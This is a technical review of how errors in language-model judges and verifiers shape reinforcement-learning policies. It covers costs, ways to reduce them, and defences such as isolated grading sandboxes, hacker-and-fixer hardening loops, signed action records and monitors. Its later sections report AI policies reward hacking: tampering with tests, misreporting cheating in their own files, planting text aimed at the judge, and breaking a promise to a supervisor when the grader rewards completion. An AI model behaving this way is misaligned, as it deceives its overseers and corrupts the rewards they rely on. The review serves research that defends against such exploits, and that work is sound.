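Errors on single rollouts seem to do more damage than errors on whole groups. Reversing 10% of individual rewards lowered a policy's score by 3.0 to 4.7 points, whereas reversing every reward in up to 15% of groups lowered it by less than 2. This is probably because single errors create a training signal in groups that should have none. If all eight responses in a group are bad and the judge passes each bad response with probability $f = 0.1$, at least one passes in 57% of cases, and a lone pass gets an advantage of +2.6. These updates cancel out over many prompts, but they add a lot of noise.

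The values of $t$ and $f$ also vary. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge without reference answers that rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems but only 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. The share of wrong responses that it passed rose from 32% to 83% when stronger models wrote them. A policy that improves during training might have the same effect, so an error rate measured before training can be badly out of date by the end.

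### When one kind of wrong answer nearly always passes

Now suppose that some wrong answers are well disguised, perhaps because they cite a real page that looks relevant, and that the judge passes 95% of them. If $e$ is the share of disguised answers, the expected reward becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[r] = 0.9p + 0.95e + 0.1(1-p-e) = 0.1 + 0.8p + 0.85e$$

Disguising an ordinary wrong answer now raises the reward more than replacing it with a good answer. The table shows the average GRPO advantages for a policy that rarely produces disguised answers.

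| Response | Share | Pass rate | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 30% | 0.90 | +1.13 |
| Wrong, ordinary | 68% | 0.10 | −0.54 |
| Wrong, disguised | 2% | 0.95 | +1.24 |

A developer who measured this judge before training would find that it passes 12% of wrong answers instead of 10%, a small increase that might not cause concern. The policy would also improve at first, because both good and disguised answers would replace ordinary wrong ones. Once the ordinary wrong answers are gone, training would favour disguised answers over good ones, because a policy that gives only disguised answers earns 0.95, compared with 0.90 for one that gives only good answers.

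The Kullback–Leibler penalty can limit how often the policy gives disguised answers. Under the optimal policy for that penalty, they would make up about 15% of responses with $\beta = 0.05$, but 91% with $\beta = 0.01$. If the judge passed disguised answers only half the time, good answers would eventually outnumber them because their average reward would be higher.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, deliberately introduced errors of this kind. They trained two small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, and made the checker also pass any response that contained a chosen word. Gupta and Joshi give the final accuracies as 85.6% with a correct checker, 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and 0.6% when it was "python". Responses that opened with "Certainly!" usually still worked through the sum, and learning stalled only because nearly every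 rollout now passed. With "python", the models stopped doing the arithmetic and instead wrote code that they couldn't run and made up its output. A word that the checker accepted only half the time did no such damage.

The checker's initial error rate poorly predicted how well the trained policy performed. In one experiment, the checker accepted answers slightly above or below the correct one, in addition to correct ones. When Egashira and colleagues made it accept wrong answers on only one side of the correct value, it made fewer errors at the start, but the trained policies were worse, probably because they learned to aim consistently too high or too low. False negatives did less harm, even in extreme cases. When the checker rejected every answer in English, the Qwen model switched to Chinese and kept improving.

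False positives also do little harm if the policy can't produce them at will. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) studied training on programming tasks whose unit tests pass some wrong programs. It reported that the weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on separate tests by only 0.20, and the share of wrong programs that passed didn't grow. The gaps were in the tests for particular tasks, so a bug that got through on one task would not help on the next. A tool-using judge can have similarly narrow gaps, such as a search index with no pages about one town, which affects only prompts about that town. But it can also have gaps that a policy could exploit on every prompt, such as Binary RAR's failure to catch claims missing from its saved pages.

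### Twelve judges and the policies they trained

In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, published in September 2026, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues measured how the errors of real judges affect a policy. They screened 52 language models as judges and used 12 of them to supply rewards. The judges, which had no tools, read responses to medical, legal and financial questions and decided which rubric criteria each response met. The policies were Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, trained with GRPO for up to about 100 updates.

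The researchers measured each judge's errors by comparing its verdicts on a fixed set of responses with those of three expensive reference models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. The reference models then scored the trained policies. The table shows some of the results for hard medical questions. The values of $t - f$ are approximate and derived from the published accuracy, precision and recall.

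| Judge | Accuracy | $t - f$ | Score of 8B policy | Score of 1.7B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | – | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| LFM2 24B | 0.52 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.03 |

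Training with LFM2 as the judge went roughly as the simple formula predicts. Its verdicts were barely better than chance, the larger policy learned little from it, and the smaller one got worse, with its average response shrinking from 808 tokens to about one. Among the other judges, accuracy is a poor predictor of how well the policy trains. Qwen3 Next 80B has about half the $t - f$ of GPT-OSS-20B and trained the 8-billion-parameter policy just as well. Qwen3 8B has respectable measured accuracy but ruined policies of all three sizes. Plesner and colleagues don't know why. An error that the policies could trigger would fit the pattern, but the researchers didn't test for one.

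Grading 1,000 medical responses cost $133.20 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $0.45 with Gemma 4 26B. Averaged over all three subjects, training with Gemma 4 26B produced 95% of the improvement achieved with the best judge in each comparison. However, the researchers picked Gemma after seeing the results. Choosing the cheapest judge with at least 80% accuracy, a rule that could be applied in advance, produced 82% of the best judge's improvement on average, but only 46% on the mixed set of easy and hard medical questions.

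The title claims more than this evidence supports. Nobody trained a policy with the reference models as judges, so those judges might have produced a better policy. There were no controlled repeat runs, so small differences between judges may be due to chance. The models that scored the policies may also share the judges' biases. In the legal and financial runs, responses grew until between 35% and 96% of them hit the length limit, and the longer responses may or may not be better. The results do show that a well-chosen cheap judge can train a small policy about as well as several more expensive ones, on criteria that a judge can check by reading.

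Other studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey found that accuracy mattered more. In one, judges with at most 81% accuracy left a policy worse than before training, while judges with at least 92% improved it. In another, on programming, the policy's best reward was 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge and 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter one. Judge errors probably do less harm with rubrics because each one has less effect on the reward. The rubrics in Plesner and colleagues' evaluation sets average 11 to 18 criteria per question, so one wrong verdict usually changes the reward only slightly, whereas a wrong pass/fail verdict on a whole response switches it between 0 and 1.

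### Asking the same judge differently

In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, also published in September, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the instructions they gave the judge. They trained two policies, with 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters, on medical and scientific questions, using either Qwen2.5-3B or GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, again without tools. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, scored the results. Each change to the instructions gave 16 comparisons, across two policies, two judges and four test sets.

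Asking the judge to rate each criterion from 0 to 10, instead of marking it true or false, led to a better policy in 10 of the 16 comparisons. With GPT-OSS-20B, it did so in 7 of 8, although the ratings matched the reference labels less well than the true/false verdicts did.

Ties are probably the explanation. With four equally weighted true/false criteria, there are only five possible rewards, so many of the eight responses in a group get the same reward and GRPO gives them the same advantage. Ratings allow 41 possible rewards, and they reduced the share of tied pairs in all eight training settings. Because GRPO depends on reward differences within a group, a judge that is slightly wrong about every response but ranks them correctly can be more useful than one that is right more often but gives most of them the same reward.

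Having the judge give its verdict before its critique produced the best policy in 12 of 16 settings, possibly because a mistaken critique can lead a weak judge to the wrong verdict. This result may not carry over to a judge with tools, which has to use them before giving a verdict.

Judging all the criteria in a single call is cheaper, but it produced the better policy in only six of the 16 comparisons. It lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings and made the smaller judge more lenient. Most differences between the policies are small, and some are no larger than the variation between repeated runs.

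The two September studies are compatible, and both found that a judge's accuracy on fixed responses doesn't reliably predict how good the trained policy will be. Plesner and colleagues mainly changed the model that judged, while Zhang and colleagues mainly changed its instructions. Plesner and colleagues cut costs partly by judging three criteria per call, which is in some tension with Zhang and colleagues' results on batching. But three criteria are far fewer than a whole rubric, and Zhang and colleagues found that batching hurt the stronger judge less. Most of the saving also came from Gemma's lower price per token, and little came from making fewer calls. A developer could therefore use a cheap judge, ask about each criterion separately, and still spend far less than on a frontier model.

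### Which tool-using judges have trained a policy

Neither study shows whether running code or searching makes a judge a better source of rewards. The table sorts the main tool-using judges by the most demanding use their developers have tested.

| Most demanding use tested | Judges |
|---|---|
| Reward during reinforcement learning | Themis, Meta's VeriScore reward, Binary RAR, Argos, VAGEN, VeriCUA |
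| Labelling, selecting or revising responses | RewardAgent, OpenRM, TIR-Judge, AgentV-RL, ARBITER |
| Judging benchmarks only | SAURON, Gandalf, Findeis and colleagues' evaluation agent |

The first row is weaker evidence for inspection than it appears, because Binary RAR's judge doesn't do its own searching and VeriCUA's judge rarely used its probe during policy training. VAGEN gives the clearest evidence that inspection helps.

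Gupta and Joshi, whose survey runs to September 2026, write that training studies of agentic verification don't exist yet. VAGEN and VeriCUA are exceptions, but the surveyed work on errors doesn't cover such judges. Nobody has planted a false positive in one, as Egashira and colleagues did with their arithmetic checker, and observed what the policy learned. Developers of the judges in the second row can adjust the balance between $t$ and $f$, as the false-positive penalty in *Beyond the Verdict* did for ARBITER, but they don't yet know which balance trains the best policy.

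### What the verdicts cost

SAURON costs about $3 per episode, so grading 1,000 prompts with eight rollouts each would cost about $24,000. Plesner and colleagues' longest runs used about 96,000 rollouts, which would cost roughly $286,000 to grade at the same price. The table compares the cost of 8,000 verdicts from different judges. Because the tasks differ greatly in length, it shows the range of possible costs but not which judge is the best value.

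| What is graded, and how | Cost per rollout | 8,000 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Personal-assistant episode, SAURON | $2.98 | $23,800 |
| Online shopping session, judge and simulated shopper | $0.59 | $4,700 |
| Medical answer, Claude Opus 4.6 without tools | $0.133 | $1,070 |
| Competition program, ARBITER (output tokens only) | $0.005 | $40 |
| Medical answer, Gemma 4 26B without tools | $0.00045 | $3.60 |

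The shopping figure comes from *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (2026), where the agent used more tokens than the judge and the simulated shopper combined. Grading is therefore only part of the compute needed to train an agent on long tasks.

Slow grading also delays training. Sanayei and colleagues found that SAURON took 17 minutes to grade ten episodes one after another, while Gandalf took 71. At SAURON's speed, grading 8,000 episodes would take more than nine days in sequence, or a little over two hours with 100 running at once. GRPO can't calculate any advantage in a group until it has all eight rewards, so each group has to wait for its slowest verdict.

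### Ways to reduce the cost

#### Caching

A judge often processes the same text many times. Plesner and colleagues put the instructions and the conversation at the start of the judge's prompt and the criteria at the end, so a provider can store the first part and reuse it for the next batch of criteria. They don't report how much this saved.

MiniMax's *Forge*, which describes the Chinese company's system for training agents, reports that merging rollouts that begin with the same text, and processing the shared part once, made training up to 40 times as fast. This speedup applies to updating the policy. The technique would probably save less computation for a judge, because the responses it reads differ from one another.

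Reusing evidence has better support, since saved web pages helped speed up Binary RAR and grouping related criteria made SAURON cheaper.

#### Asynchronous grading

A training system can grade each rollout as soon as it finishes, while others are still running, so that processors don't sit idle. The evidence comes from rollout scheduling, where waiting times are also uneven. MiniMax's rollouts take from seconds to hours. A single slow task can stall everything if the system always waits for the oldest rollout, but if it trains on whatever finishes first, the early updates consist mostly of short, easy tasks.

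MiniMax uses a sliding window as a compromise. With 1,000 rollouts in the queue and a window of 300, the system may use any finished rollout among the oldest 300, but it can't use the rest until the oldest ones are done. The same rule would suit a slow judge, since rollouts that are quick to grade are probably easier too. MiniMax doesn't publish a comparison of policies trained with and without the window.

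#### Routing

A developer can run a fast check on every rollout and a slower one only where it might change the result. Gupta and Joshi describe TinyV, which sends a maths answer to a small language model only if a fixed program has rejected it. TinyV raised the policy's accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each update 6% slower. A similar combination with a different model raised accuracy by 2.3 points and training time by 25.7%.

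Rechecking only the rejected answers works in maths because a program that compares answers almost never passes a wrong one. It would not help against the disguised answers in the earlier example, because 95% of those pass the first check and so never reach the second. In that case, the developer should recheck the responses that pass. The judge in that example passes about 36% of rollouts, so sending only those to SAURON would cost about $8,500 per 1,000 prompts, instead of $24,000 for every rollout. This cost would rise during training as more responses passed.

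Another option is to use the expensive judge for some updates and the cheap one for the rest. Egashira and colleagues tested this by alternating their faulty checker with a correct one. Using the correct checker for one update in ten was enough to get past the plateau. Preventing the collapse required using it for every second update, which would save only half the money. In most cases the policy kept producing the trigger but learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

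#### Cheaper judges

The Gemma results are the best evidence for using a smaller model. Running the model on one's own hardware can also take little compute. Gemma 4 26B needed about half a second of H100 time to grade a medical answer, or 14 hours for all 96,000 rollouts in a run. These figures are for a judge that makes one short pass through a text. An agent judge may call its model dozens of times, and a weak model that searches in the wrong place can use more tokens than a stronger one and reach a worse verdict.

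Making a judge more accurate can also improve the trained policy very little. Gupta and Joshi cite xVerify, a maths judge that was far more accurate than a standard answer-matching program on a fixed set of answers but improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points.

#### Distilling the judge

Distillation trains a small, fast model to reproduce the verdicts of a slow one. In two examples, the distilled model learned to reason about evidence but relies on tools to collect it. VeriFastScore, the faster version of VeriScore, still needs search results, and TIR-Judge-Distill still runs Python.

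A model that also lacked tools would have the same limitation as a preference reward model. It could learn that SAURON often rejects reports with suspiciously round totals, but it couldn't check the bank account, which shows $1,832.48. It would therefore pass any wrong total that looks normal, and the policy could produce such totals on every prompt. This distilled judge is safer as a low-compute first check in a routing system, with the original judge rechecking a sample of the responses it passes.

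## Finding and closing the ways a policy can exploit the judge

A judge that can open the bank account will reject a wrong total even if it looks normal, so a policy gains nothing by producing one. But to check the total, the judge has to read files that the policy wrote and run programs on them, and a policy could learn to interfere with both steps.

### What tools close and what they open

Tools help a judge most when a policy could otherwise earn reward for answers that only look right. Alibaba's Qwen team (2026) saw this when training a policy to build web pages, as described in *The Verification Horizon*. Judges that read the code and looked at fixed screenshots favoured longer code, and the policy learned to pad its pages. Another judge scored recordings of scripted clicks and scrolling in a live browser. The policy trained with that judge did better on test tasks, and its output length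 stayed stable.

Tools give the policy new ways to exploit the judge, through what the judge reads and where it runs. A file, web page or log may contain text meant to influence the judge, or a record of a test that never ran. If the judge runs code in the policy's own sandbox, the policy may already have changed the programs the judge relies on. Tools also fail, and if a failure leads to a good score, the policy can learn to cause failures. Being good at judging doesn't protect the judge. *Grading the Graders* (2026) describes a verifier that got all 42 of its test cases right but failed in use, because the model it was checking had chosen which parts of the problem to send it.

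### Isolating the grader

The first defence is to grade in a separate sandbox that the policy can't reach. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a paper on training groups of agents, explains why checks inside the policy's sandbox aren't enough. The agents can rewrite almost any file there, including the standard tools a check would use to detect changes. Fingerprinting those tools doesn't help, because the fingerprinting program is in the same sandbox. Uploading a clean checker doesn't help either, because the agents control the shell that runs it.

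*Who Grades the Agent?* (2026) treats every file the agent touched and any code it wrote as untrusted. That code may keep running after the agent has finished. Two tests of AI agents, *sudo L7* (2026) and *Claw-Eval* (2026), therefore bring in the rubric or the grading scripts only after the agent stops. *sudo L7* also ends any processes the agent left behind.

The next step is to pass the grader only what it needs. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues automate this in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026). They run a reference solution, note which files it changes, and copy only those files into the grading sandbox. The first list of files is deliberately broad, and later repairs shorten it. For a programming task, the list might shrink to one source file and exclude the folder of tests beside it.

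A judge that needs the trace should get it from the software that runs the agent. *Truthgate* (2026) demonstrates this with eight scripted agents, some honest and some cheating. A judge that read the agents' own files missed the cheating whenever the files misreported or omitted it. When the same judge read the copy kept by the software, it caught everything that a scorer working from signed records caught. Because the agents were scripted, the test shows how the deception works but does not measure how often real agents try it.

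Even the files a grader needs can contain text meant to influence it. *sudo L7* has its grader ignore instruction files left in the workspace and uses tags to separate test output from the grading prompt. It takes the grade from the grader's own output, never from a file the agent could have written.

### Attacking the grader before training does

A developer can have other models look for the remaining flaws. Zeng and colleagues told three frontier models to pass 1,860 terminal tasks without doing the work or seeing the checkers' code. The models succeeded on 409 tasks, or 22%. Some tasks had several independent flaws, so fixing one would not have been enough.

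The researchers' hardening method therefore repeats a cycle:

1. A hacker model, which can read the checker's code, tries to pass the task without doing it.
2. If it succeeds, a fixer model changes the checker, the agent's environment or the list of files that the grading sandbox receives.
3. The change stands only if a reviewer finds that the task's real requirements are intact, stored honest solutions still pass, and a model that hasn't seen the checker can still solve the task.
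4. The hacker attacks the repaired version.

Up to 15 rounds were run with a fairly weak model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and the result was then tested against stronger models. The table shows the percentage of Claude Opus 5's attempts that passed on 102 tasks.

| Version of the tasks | Honest attempts | Attacks without help | Attacks using published exploits | Attacks with the checker's code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
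| Original | 93.1 | 69.9 | 95.4 | 99.3 |
| Separate sandbox only | 94.4 | 30.1 | 18.3 | 96.1 |
| Separate sandbox and repairs | 91.2 | 12.1 | 5.2 | 63.1 |
| Repairs without a separate sandbox | 91.2 | 33.3 | 82.0 | 92.8 |
| Separate sandbox and untested repairs | 71.2 | 7.5 | 4.9 | 57.5 |

The separate sandbox stops most published exploits but does little against an attacker who can read the checker's code. Repairs reduce that attacker's success rate, but it is still high at 63.1%. Skipping the tests in step 3 makes the checker slightly harder to fool but lowers honest success by 20 points.

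A policy in training usually can't read the checker's code, so the column for attacks without help is closer to its situation. But training reinforces any exploit that succeeds, and a policy has thousands of attempts. On 155 automatically generated tasks, Opus 5's success rate without help fell from 90.1% to 35.1%, which still leaves plenty to exploit. Zeng and colleagues haven't yet trained a policy on hardened tasks, and their checkers are fixed programs. A judge that writes a new script for each response has no fixed code to repair, so a developer would have to apply the method to the judge's instructions and evidence.

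*Signed RL Environments* (Ghosh, 2026) tests graders against scripted cheats before release. The agent can act only through recorded routes. Software outside the agent's reach signs a record of every command, every network request and every time a forbidden file is opened, so later edits to the record can be detected. A program without network access then computes the reward from this record, which also contains the final state. A grader passes the release test only if every honest solution scores 1 and every cheat scores 0. The three released tasks have four honest solutions and 40 cheats in total, and each newly discovered loophole becomes another scripted cheat.

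In one task, the agent has to replace a leaked key without opening files that hold other services' secrets. Three Claude models opened such a file in 11 of 24 episodes, typically while searching the whole project for leftover copies of the old key. The final state does not show this, and in the transcript it looks like careful checking. After Ghosh added a paragraph that restated the rule at that step and said that searches counted, the number fell to 0 of 24. Many of the agents had probably misunderstood the rule rather than ignored it, so a developer who sees a violation should check the instructions before blaming the policy.

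Trial runs and hostile reviews revealed exploits that the first scripted cheats had missed, and honest work that the graders had wrongly scored 0. In 127 later episodes on eight tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 took no shortcut that a grader would have rewarded. But Opus had not been trained against these graders, and Ghosh warns that a policy trained against them might find more exploits.

### Which flaw a policy finds first

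When an audit turns up several flaws, the most urgent isn't necessarily the one that fools the judge most reliably. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predict the order from a quantity they call exposure:

$$\text{exposure} = N\,\hat{p}\,f$$

A flawed pattern is rewarded about $N\hat{p}f$ times per update, where $N$ is the number of responses per update, $\hat{p}$ is the share of the starting policy's responses that contain the pattern, and $f$ is the rate at which the judge passes it. With 256 responses per update, a pattern that appears in 2% of them and passes 61% of the time is rewarded about 3.1 times per update. One that appears in 0.5% and passes 90% of the time is rewarded only about 1.2 times, so the policy will probably exploit the first pattern sooner.

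The researchers tested this with a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, seven judges without tools, and 14 kinds of empty or meaningless answer to maths problems. The policy exploited the judge in 12 of 36 runs. The pattern with the highest exposure came first in all 12, while the one with the highest $f$ came first in only six. All 12 runs used hard prompts, where a lone false pass gets a large advantage.

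These patterns were so rare in the original policy that Lyu and colleagues had to plant them in its fine-tuning data, and none of the three runs without planting led to exploitation. Exposure predicts only the first exploit. In four runs with two planted patterns, the judge passed the pattern that was exploited first less often than the other, and in three of these runs the other pattern later took over. Removing one flaw is therefore a reason to repeat the audit, which requires only about 4,000 responses from the starting policy, roughly 5% of what one of these training runs generates, and a check of how often the judge passes each bad pattern.

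### When a tool fails

A judge whose search times out has learned nothing about the response, and any score it gives will be arbitrary. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward as an Agent for Embodied World Models*, built a judge that refuses to grade in such cases. It scores generated videos of robots carrying out instructions, using a motion tracker and a model that measures how surprising the movement is. The reward is

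$$R = \begin{cases} \text{no grade} & \text{if a required tool or consistency check fails} \\ 0 & \text{if the task failed or essential evidence isn't visible} \\ \text{partial or full credit} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The system retries an ungraded rollout or leaves it out of training. Suppose that in a GRPO group of eight, three rollouts pass, four fail, and the tool times out on the eighth, which is a good response. Counting the timeout as a fail would give that rollout an advantage of −0.77 and discourage a good response. Counting it as a pass would reward any policy that learned to break the tool. If the system leaves the rollout out, the three passes each get an advantage of +1.15 and the four fails each get −0.87.

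Li and colleagues tested the judge on 60 clips that deserved no reward. Without its final check for failure, the judge gave 48 of them a positive score, and with the check, none. With a different underlying model, the check reduced the number from 51 to three. This stricter rule for giving zero didn't cause more wrong zeros on 20 clips that showed real progress. However, the reference labels came from an automatic process, and the researchers had developed the judge on the same clips. These tests also cover only the rule for giving zero. No experiment isolates the rule for withholding a grade, so the case for it rests on the reasoning above.

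Withholding a grade when the tool fails leaves a smaller loophole, because a bad response that breaks the tool avoids the −0.87. A developer should therefore track how often tools fail and on which rollouts. If there are signs of tampering, the reward should be zero instead, as in Ghosh's system, where a gap in the signed record removes the whole reward. Many grades can also be missing. In *Incident-Arena* (2026), only 2,272 of 3,000 trials received scores from all four judges because model providers refused some requests, which the researchers recorded as abstentions, not as verdicts.

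### Auditing samples by hand

People still need to check the judge on fresh examples. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a judge agreed with human labels 80% of the time on the 15 directories used to tune it, but only 51.9% on the full set of 54 code repositories.

Auditors should mainly read responses that the judge passed, since the policy learns from false positives. If 1% of passing responses exploit some flaw, a random sample of 100 has a 63% chance of containing at least one of them, and a sample of 300 has a 95% chance. Auditors also need the trace. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine learning tasks and had two judges look for cheating. In one type of task, the judges agreed on 41 cases, and in all 41 the evidence was in the trace and not directly visible in the final code.

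Cases where a judge and a fixed checker disagree are also worth reading. *SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang et al., 2026) compared the two on about 1,000 runs of computer-using agents and found 71 disagreements. Reviewers who didn't know which verdict came from the judge agreed with it more often than with the checker. But reading only the disagreements can't reveal a mistake that both make, so the random sample is still necessary.

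### Scalability, faithfulness and robustness

The Qwen team assess verifiers by three properties. Scalability means that a verifier uses few enough resources to run throughout training. Faithfulness is how much of the user's real intention it measures, and robustness is how reliable its verdicts remain as the policy improves and learns to exploit them. They think most verifiers have only two of these properties.

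| Verifier | Scalable | Faithful | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | Yes | Only in part | Fairly |
| Language model as judge | Yes | Yes | No |
| Expert review | No | Yes | Yes |

Tools can make a judge more faithful by giving it better evidence, and more robust by making false claims easier to catch. They improve robustness only if the policy cannot tamper with the evidence. Tools also make the judge harder to scale. SAURON, for example, costs about $3 per rollout.

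Even then, a policy can find an exploit that the tests don't cover. The Qwen team trained a coding agent on real software bugs after hiding later versions of the code and blocking network access where a task didn't need it. Apparently because of these measures, rollouts that tampered with the tests or the grading system passed less often than average. But rollouts that retrieved an existing solution passed 72% of the time, compared with 60% overall.

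They therefore added a monitor that reads each rollout's commands, network requests and edits, and penalises known shortcuts. After each stage of training, a reviewing agent examines recent rollouts and adds any new shortcuts it finds to the monitor's list. The table averages three software benchmarks.

| Training | Passed without a shortcut | Passed with a shortcut | All passes |
|---|---|---|---|
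| Tests only | 40.22 | 28.57 | 68.79 |
| Tests and monitor | 60.53 | 0.56 | 61.09 |

This is a large improvement, but the same monitor supplied the penalty and measured the result, so the 0.56% doesn't include shortcuts the monitor can't recognise. The researchers conclude that no fixed reward stays effective as the policy improves. Their experiments can't establish that for every task, but they support updating the checks during training.

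### Signs to watch during training

The last column of that table shows why reward alone is a poor guide. The policy trained without the monitor passed more tests, so a developer who looked only at the pass rate would have chosen the worse policy. The clearest warning is a reward that keeps rising while quality on separate tasks stays flat or falls. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that the reward of a policy trained with a language model as judge rose while the policy's accuracy declined. The measure of quality has to come from hidden tests or from people, because the training judge would repeat its mistakes.

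A sudden perfect score is also a reason to suspect cheating. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, runs in which an agent had found a way to cheat scored 100% on all six test suites, while runs without cheating scored between 35.3% and 88.9%.

Another sign of exploitation is a drop in the judge's tool calls. If the judge is in training, it may have learned to guess, as in the verdict-only run that preceded ARBITER. If its weights are frozen, the cause must be a change in the tools or in the responses. The policy may be writing clearer answers that need less checking, or it may have learned to make answers look as if they need no checking. A developer can tell which by forcing the judge to use its tools on a sample of the responses it passed without them.

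Growing disagreement between judges can reveal an exploit that works on only one of them. To detect that growth, a developer needs to know how much the judges disagreed at the start, because some are stricter than others. In *Incident-Arena*, one judge flagged far more trials as suspicious than the others did. Raw agreement can also mislead when most verdicts are the same. The two judges in *BAITBENCH* agreed on 86.4% of runs in one type of task, but their Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was only 0.52. These figures imply that chance would have produced about 72% agreement. A developer could regularly run a second judge from another company on a sample of rollouts and look for a fall in kappa.

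### When the policy learns to side with its grader

A policy may also learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that, which is more general than learning any single exploit. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because, whenever the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking policy behaves the same as one that follows the developers' wishes.

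The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separate the two by changing what a model believes. They fine-tune two copies of it on invented documents. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewards a feature $f$, such as a compact way of writing loops, and the developers want the opposite. The second copy's documents reverse these preferences. The measure is the difference in how often the copies produce the feature:

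$$\text{gap} = P(f \mid \text{grader wants } f) - P(f \mid \text{developers want } f)$$

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The researchers measured the gap at several stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the average gap tended to grow as reinforcement learning continued.

Another test concerned honesty. An agent promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but then could finish its task only by breaking that promise.

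| Stage of training | Broke the promise, grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

This is strong evidence that the late version's honesty depended on what it believed about its grader, but it comes from one training run, and the size of the trend varied between evaluations. The documents also affected behaviour in other ways, since both sets made the early version break fewer promises than before.

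Better checks would help with part of this. A judge that inspects the trace can detect that the agent used the forbidden tool, so breaking the promise would no longer earn reward. Closing exploits may also limit reward-seeking itself. Højmark and colleagues measured a gap of 86 points in a version of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b trained to cheat on tests, compared with 33 in the ordinary version.

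But even a perfect judge could not tell from a policy's behaviour during training whether it is honest because its developers want that or because it expects honesty to be rewarded. An honest answer gets a reward of 1 in both cases, so the advantage is the same and the update doesn't favour the better motive. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the study, points out that a reward-seeking policy could still misbehave where nobody is grading it. It recommends testing for reward-seeking at several points during training, because a reward-seeking model may also do well on ordinary alignment tests.
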